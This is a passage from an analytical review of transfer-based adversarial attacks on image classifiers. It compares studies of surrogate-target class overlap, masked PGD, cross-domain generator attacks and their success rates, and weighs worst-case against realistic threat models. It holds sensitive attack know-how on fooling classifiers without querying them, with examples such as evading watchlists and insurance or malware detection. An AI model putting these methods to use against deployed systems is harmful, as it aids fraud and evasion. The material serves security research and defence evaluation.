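Richards and colleagues found that an attacker who shares more classes or training data with the target does not always do better. Their tests, on pictures of clothing, animals and everyday objects, mainly used ordinary PGD. Other researchers have designed attacks for surrogates and targets with different class lists, and some of these work even if the two models have no class in common.

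### Half the classes and half the data

Richards and colleagues split each image collection between a surrogate model and a target model, and gave each model half of the classes. This let them vary the number of shared classes without changing the length of either class list.

CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 classes of small photographs, with 500 training pictures per class. The surrogate and the target each learn 50 classes. If they share 25 classes, each model has another 25 of its own, and the remaining 25 go unused. The researchers also varied how many training pictures of the shared classes the two models had in common. If each model trains on 250 pictures per class, it uses 12,500 in total.

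| Data overlap in the shared classes | Common pictures per shared class | Common pictures in total | Share of each training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 125 | 3,125 | 25% |
| 100% | 250 | 6,250 | 50% |

Even at 100% data overlap, the two training sets share only half of their pictures, because the other half shows classes that only one model learns. Unless the data overlap is zero, fewer shared classes also mean fewer shared pictures, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of sharing classes from the effect of sharing pictures.

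The measure of success was the target's loss of accuracy on new pictures of the shared classes. A drop from 70% to 40%, for example, is a success of 30 percentage points. A target that starts at 50% can lose at most 50 points, so the same drop can mean more for one target than for another.

The perturbation budget was 0.3. PGD ran for 1,000 steps of 0.01 each, although 100 steps were enough in most cases. Richards and colleagues repeated each combination of class and data overlap five times, randomly choosing new shared classes and pictures each time, and averaged the results. For CIFAR-100, they tested five levels of each kind of overlap, for a total of 25 combinations and 250 trained models.

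### Correlations that change sign

The table shows how attack success correlated with the two kinds of overlap. A correlation coefficient is 1 if two quantities rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

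| Dataset | Picture size in pixels | Correlation with class overlap | Correlation with data overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 84 × 84 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack tended to do worse when the surrogate was trained on more of the target's training pictures. On CIFAR-100, it tended to do worse when the two models shared more classes. Richards and colleagues could not explain either result. They point out that a surrogate with other classes pushes pictures into regions outside the target's training data, and that no theory covers the combination of this effect with adversarial examples.

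The two negative correlations are weaker evidence than the large positive ones. On CIFAR-100, the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is about 66% for data overlap but only 9% for class overlap. If the coefficients come from the 25 averages, chance would produce a value between −0.40 and 0.40 about 95% of the time. The −0.31 for CIFAR-100 falls within this range, and the −0.43 for CIFAR-10 is close to its edge. Richards and colleagues say that the differences between runs are too small to explain the negative result on CIFAR-100, but they report no significance test.

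Success also varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes, on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. In a more detailed experiment on Mini-ImageNet, the variation was high with 25 or fewer shared classes. An attacker with only one attempt would have to plan for a worse than average result.

Part of this variation probably comes from the measurement. With two shared classes, the result depends on which two the researchers drew. If success differs between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over two random classes has a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for 50 classes. This uncertainty matters more to someone who wants to disguise pictures of one or two classes than to someone whose pictures cover many.

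### What adversarial training did

Richards and colleagues then adversarially trained both the surrogate and the target, using a fast method based on single gradient steps. On Mini-ImageNet, the adversarially trained target was less accurate under attack than the ordinary one, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The gap tended to widen as the models shared fewer classes, but it hardly depended on how much data they shared. Their explanation is that adversarial training prepares a model for perturbations built from its own classes, and a surrogate with other classes produces a different kind.

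The paper describes this as adversarial training helping the attacker, but the hardened models also made more mistakes on unaltered pictures. For example, if an ordinary target's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% under attack and a hardened target's falls from 48% to 36%, the hardened target ends up 4 points less accurate, even though the attack lowered its accuracy by only 12 points instead of 20. By the paper's own measure, the attack was generally less successful against hardened models. The target's owner therefore does lose the 5.9 points of accuracy, but the attack did not necessarily cause that loss.

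The experiment also hardened both models at once, and perturbations made on hardened surrogates can transfer unusually well. To find out whether the owner should harden the target, the researchers also needed to attack a hardened target with an ordinary surrogate.

### Masked PGD

PGD may push a picture towards a class that the target does not have, as in the earlier example with the lynx. Richards and colleagues tried to prevent this with masked PGD, which hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes during each calculation:

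1. Feed the current version of the picture to the surrogate and read off its logits.
2. Draw a random mask, a list with a one or a zero for every class, and multiply each logit by its entry.
3. Calculate the loss from the masked logits and change the picture by one PGD step.
4. Repeat this with other masks, 100 in total, and average the resulting perturbations.
5. Begin the next PGD iteration, up to a total of 250.

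If the mask hides "lynx", the attack can only push a picture of a cat towards "fox" or "dog", or away from "cat". A change that helps under many masks does not depend on any one wrong class.

The printed algorithm has several errors that would affect anyone repeating the work. It adds the perturbation to the surrogate's masked output instead of to the image. This is impossible for CIFAR-100, because the perturbation has 3,072 values and the output has only 50. The algorithm also resets the average at the start of every iteration without having used it. The researchers must have run something different from what they printed.

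Multiplying a class's logit by zero doesn't remove the class either, because softmax turns a logit of zero into e⁰ = 1, so the class still gets some probability. The figures below use the logits from the first section, which were 3 for cat, 2 for lynx, 0 for fox and −1 for dog.

| Class | Lynx logit multiplied by zero | Lynx removed |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| lynx | 4.5% | none |
| fox | 4.5% | 4.7% |
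| dog | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Masking "dog" would change its logit from −1 to zero and raise its probability from 1.3% to 3.4%. To remove a class, the attacker would have to set its logit to a very large negative number.

This flaw may do little harm. A masked logit stays at zero however the picture changes, so the gradient can't push the picture towards that class. The zero logit does change the balance between the other classes. If lynx is absent, the gradient pushes the cat logit down with a weight of 0.064 and pushes the fox and dog logits up with the same combined weight. If the lynx logit is zero, the weights are 0.105 for cat and 0.061 for fox and dog combined. This puts more weight on lowering the cat logit, which is useful against a target with any class list.

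The paper also overstates the amount of computation. With 250 iterations and 100 masks, masked PGD calculates 25,000 gradients per picture, not 250,000. This is still 25 times as many as ordinary PGD with 1,000 steps.

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, masked PGD almost eliminated the effect of class overlap on average success, which was only slightly lower when the models shared fewer classes. Sharing more data consistently increased success. The attacker no longer needs to know how many classes the models share to predict the average result, but individual attacks may still be unpredictable. The paper reports only that variation between runs stayed low when the models shared all their classes.

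### How far the results reach

Richards and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, much larger than the maximum of 16/255, or about 0.06, in the attacks described below. Noise of this size could damage a classifier's accuracy even if it were random. Such damage would not depend on overlap, and could hide the effect that the experiment was meant to measure. The paper includes no comparison with random noise, such as the one Bortsova and colleagues made for medical images by shuffling the pixels of each perturbation.

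The pictures were small. The surrogate always had the target's architecture, and both models were trained on pictures from the same collection, so even at 0% data overlap the attacker had data of the same kind and quality as the target's owner. A real attacker would probably have neither advantage.

The class lists also overlapped unusually neatly, with each class either on both lists with the same meaning or on only one. In real lists, classes can partly overlap in meaning, for example if one model recognises "dog" and the other recognises 20 dog breeds. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that this is likely in practice and leave it to later work.

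They checked their results on the full ImageNet collection, but had enough computing time for only one run of each combination, so they could not measure how much the results vary. The check covered 2, 50 and 100 shared classes. If each model had 500 classes, as the design implies, the class overlap never exceeded 20%. They estimated that a complete study would take about 40,000 hours on one graphics processor, or more than four years.

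The experiments show that a mismatch in classes and data can make transfer hard to predict for small images. None of them used biometric, medical or malware data, so they don't provide an estimate of attack success in the three fields where the paper calls its threat model realistic.

### Aiming at a class when the lists differ

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested surrogates whose class lists only partly matched the target's, a year before Richards and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of the effect of class overlap. The earlier study didn't vary the overlap in small steps, but it used a realistic budget of 16/255 and a surrogate with a different architecture.

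Two of their datasets had 15 classes each, and ten class names appeared in both. For each shared name, the two datasets took their pictures from different ImageNet classes. For example, one model learned "bird" from species such as magpies and jays, and the other from species such as robins and chickadees. The attacker here has a good idea of the target's classes but has to collect separate pictures and receives no answers from the target.

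The attack is targeted and uses the surrogate's intermediate layers as well as its output. For each chosen layer, a small additional network learns to estimate the probability that the layer's values come from a picture of the desired class. The attacker then changes a picture to raise these estimates in several layers at once, while moving the picture's features away from those of the original. The table shows the share of pictures to which the target gave the desired label, both for this attack and for one that uses only the surrogate's output.

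| Surrogate | Target | Output only | Several layers and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classes, same data as the target | 15 classes | 21.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 classes, ten shared, no shared pictures | 15 classes | 11.7% | 63.1% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 15 classes | 3.3% | 36.3% |
| 15 broad classes from ImageNet | 1,000 classes | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| 20 broad classes from ImageNet | 1,000 classes | 2.7% | 23.9% |

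The surrogate in the third row was trained on all of the target's training pictures, but it was a poorer stand-in than the one in the second row, which was trained on none of them. Excluding the output layer from the attack raised its success only to 45.5%. Classes of similar breadth may therefore matter more to an attacker than the same pictures. This fits the finding of Richards and colleagues that sharing more data doesn't always help, although the two studies used different attacks.

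This attack requires the surrogate and the target to share the desired class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, removed that requirement by using surrogates and targets with no class in common. The attacker first sends ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes to the target and records the labels it returns. If the target often labels house cats "big cat", then "house cat" can serve as a proxy for "big cat". To make the target output "big cat", the attacker alters a picture so that the surrogate's inner layers respond as they would to a house cat.

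With two surrogates and six different targets, the average success rates for some of the pairs were as follows.

| Desired class on the target | Proxy class on the surrogate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| dog | spaniel | 69.2% |
| large vehicle | small vehicle | 65.3% |
| snake | lizard | 56.5% |
| big cat | house cat | 54.1% |
| beetle | spider | 5.7% |
| large vehicle | boat | 2.1% |

These pairs were all among the 11 that looked most promising in the target's answers, so results for an arbitrary class would probably be lower. Success also depended on the original picture. Attempts to produce "snake" succeeded for 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. In a second test, where the two lists had less in common, the best pair reached 44.8%.

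The first step requires the target's labels, so a no-feedback attacker cannot carry it out. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that an attentive attacker could guess the pairs, since most are intuitive. But guessing "boat" for "large vehicle" is also intuitive, and that pair almost always failed. Without feedback, an attacker could not tell it from the good ones.

The attack was much more reliable at causing some error than at producing the desired label. In a larger test, the surrogates recognised ImageNet's objects and the targets recognised 365 kinds of scene, such as campsites and churches. For 20 selected pairs, the target misclassified between 75.6% and 94.8% of the altered pictures, even where it gave few of them the desired label.

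### Attacks that need only a wrong answer

An attacker who accepts any wrong label does not need to know the target's classes. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker who has ImageNet and models trained on it, but knows nothing about the target's data or task and cannot query the target. They trained a generator, a network that alters images, to change the values in a middle layer of an ImageNet surrogate as much as possible. Middle layers respond to fairly general features, which models for other tasks are likely to use as well.

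They also tried two additions. One randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training pictures to imitate other datasets. The other averages the surrogate's feature maps, which show where in a picture each feature occurs, to find the areas that matter most. With a budget of 10/255, the method beat earlier attacks by up to 7.71% on average for broad categories and 25.91% for fine ones, such as car models or bird species.

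*CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumptions but trains the surrogate on ImageNet without labels. The surrogate learns to give similar outputs for two differently cropped or blurred versions of the same picture, so it has no class list to overfit to. The attacker then changes a picture to disrupt three of the surrogate's intermediate layers and its final output.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained 16 targets from scratch, one for each combination of four architectures and four datasets, so that no target started from ImageNet weights. They also ran several earlier attacks with the same budget of 16/255, including CDA, a generator-based attack from 2019, and a standard output-layer attack with momentum, which partly preserves the attack's direction from step to step. The table shows the average success rate across the four targets for each dataset.

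| Target's task | Output-layer attack | Beyond ImageNet Attack, better version | CDA | CDTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 35.2% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| Flowers | 16.8% | 19.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Birds | 18.3% | 42.5% | 57.4% | 81.6% |
| Food | 44.7% | 83.5% | 88.5% | 94.2% |

CDA did better than Beyond ImageNet Attack on all four tasks, although Zhang and colleagues had reported the opposite for their own targets. The larger budget, the different targets or an extra blurring step in the rerun could explain the difference. A ranking of attacks from one set of targets may not hold for another, which is a problem for an attacker who has to choose without testing.

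Even with CDTA, success ranged from 15.8% for one flower classifier to 94.6% for one food classifier. The paper doesn't say whether it excluded pictures that a target already misclassified, and including them would inflate all the rates. An attacker who sees none of the target's answers would not know whether it behaves more like the flower classifiers or the food classifiers.

Results on a real business dataset were much lower. In *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet models on pictures that customers had submitted for an insurance policy against allergic reactions to cosmetics, then attacked the fine-tuned models. The attacker knew neither the data nor the number of classes, but could download the public ImageNet models.

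With a budget of 10/255, the attack changed the target's label for about 22% of the insurance pictures when the attacker started from the same public model as the target, and for 14% to 17% when the attacker started from a different one. Knowing the target's starting point helped, as it did with the medical models. But this was an early attack, and CDTA's results on other data suggest that newer methods could do better.

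### A charge of leaked data

In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) argue that several earlier targeted attacks only appeared to work without the target's data. Those attacks trained a generator on public images but judged its output with a surrogate trained on the supposedly unknown dataset. Some also used images from that dataset to learn what the desired class looks like. The generator therefore received information that a real attacker would not have.

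The charge resembles the complaint by Richards and colleagues that surrogates in earlier studies had the target's training data. It does not apply to the 2021 study by Inkawhich and colleagues, or to their 2020 test with ten shared classes, because the surrogates there were trained on separate pictures. In their other 2020 tests, the surrogate and target shared training pictures, as they state openly in the paper. Gonçalves and colleagues direct the charge at attacks including an older one by members of the same group.

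Their own method, CD-MTA, specifies the desired class with an example picture instead of a name. The generator receives the picture to be altered and a picture of the desired class, and learns to make the first resemble the second in a middle layer of the surrogate. All training uses ImageNet. During the attack, the attacker doesn't need a list of the target model's classes or any answers from it, but does need a suitable picture and some reason to believe that the model has a class for that picture.

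The next table compares the success rates with those an attacker would achieve if the target's labels were random. Each range covers several surrogates and, for the first three datasets, several targets. The budget was 16/255.

| Target's data | Classes | Random label | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 5.9–12.8% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 4.8–18.7% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1% | 5.3–21.1% |
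| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 2.9–4.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 10% | 15.7–19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 9.0–13.1% |
| STL-10, everyday objects | 10 | 10% | 5.8–6.7% |

CD-MTA does clearly better than chance for birds, cars and aircraft, while two earlier methods stayed below 2%. It barely beats chance for CIFAR-10 and does worse than chance for STL-10. Gonçalves and colleagues call the results modest. A 20% success rate would rarely be enough for an attacker who needs a particular label and has only one chance. The rates are also far below the best that Inkawhich and colleagues reported in 2021, but those results came from tests that used selected pairs, only 15 classes and some of the target's outputs.

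An attacker who gets no answers from the target model can thus often cause a wrong label, but can seldom choose which one. That is enough for someone who wants to avoid a watchlist match, but not for the patient who wants a high pain grade. It is also enough for a malware author if the detector has only two labels, because any wrong label for a malicious file is then "benign".

### Worst case or likely case

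Researchers disagree about what such results are good for. On one side, Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle and want designers to assume that the attacker knows the system. An attacker can gain this knowledge without warning if an employee leaves with the training data, a company publishes its class list for customers, or a hospital switches to a public foundation model. A defence that works only while the attacker knows little would then fail, and its owner might not notice.

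In a 2020 study of mismatched classes, Inkawhich and colleagues warned that a company that relies on keeping its data secret may have "a false sense of security". The company may limit queries and consider the problem solved, although a transfer attack needs few or none. Gonçalves and colleagues, who also studied mismatched classes, add that owners may choose weaker defences because stronger ones reduce accuracy.

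On the other side, Richards and colleagues argue that researchers can learn little about attackers who lack the target's exact training data by testing one who has it. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise want researchers to consider what an attack costs and what real attackers do. Defences can also make a classifier less accurate, as in the stateful detection study described earlier, where adversarial training nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered images. If a hospital accepted twice as many wrong diagnoses to stop an attack that nobody attempts, it would harm its patients.

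Suppose an insurer expects ten campaigns a year, each with 100 fraudulent claims of $200. It loses $200,000 a year if every altered image succeeds, but $60,000 if 30% succeed. A defence that prevents all of these losses for $100,000 a year is worthwhile only in the first case, so an insurer that always assumes the worst case would spend too much if the lower figure is right.

But the lower figure depends on the attack the insurer used to estimate it. If a better method succeeds in 60% of cases, the loss is $120,000 and the defence becomes worthwhile again. A realistic estimate therefore has to allow for better attacks as well as limited knowledge, and it needs regular revision. The worst case changes less, so it is better suited to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the design of a medical device that hospitals will use for ten years.

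Richards and colleagues don't fully belong to one side, since they limit the attacker's knowledge of data and classes but not of the architecture.

### What a lower bound can and cannot tell

Richards and colleagues propose using masked PGD to estimate a lower bound on an attack's success. The attacker, or a defender assessing the risk, trains a surrogate and a stand-in for the target on datasets that share few classes and no images, attacks the surrogate with masked PGD, and measures how much accuracy the stand-in loses. More overlap should only raise the success rate, so this unfavourable case should give the minimum. Testing it alone takes less than a twentieth of the resources needed to test every combination.

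This minimum is an average over several runs, so an attacker with only one chance can do worse. If five runs give 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 points, the average is 30, but an attacker who needs at least 30 would have failed in two of them. The real campaign could also score below all five runs. If the real target is like the simulated ones, the chance of this is one in six, because the campaign and the five runs are each equally likely to give the lowest result. With 19 runs, the chance is one in 20.

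The real target may also differ from the simulated ones in ways the attacker did not consider, such as its architecture or how it crops pictures. The actual success rate could then be far below the supposed minimum.

For a defender, a high lower bound is a serious warning because it comes from an attack that someone could carry out with little knowledge. A low one is not reassuring, since it shows only that one particular attack did poorly. For example, an owner who tested the bird classifiers of Li, Wu and colleagues with the output-layer attack would have measured a success rate of 18.3%, but CDTA reached 81.6% with the same budget and no more knowledge of the target.

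Giving the simulated attacker full knowledge makes the test stricter but doesn't remove this problem. A white-box attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad. The stateful detectors described earlier looked secure in their designers' tests, but later attacks adapted to those detectors got past them.

To certify that a classifier is safe, its owner needs an upper bound on the success of any possible attack. For an image, this could be a proof that no perturbation within the budget ε changes the label. Such a proof would not depend on what the attacker knows about the training data or the class list. Richards and colleagues call for more research on provably secure defences, but did not test any. Even a proof for pixel changes up to ε would not cover a malware author who adds several megabytes to a program, or a patient who grimaces at the camera.
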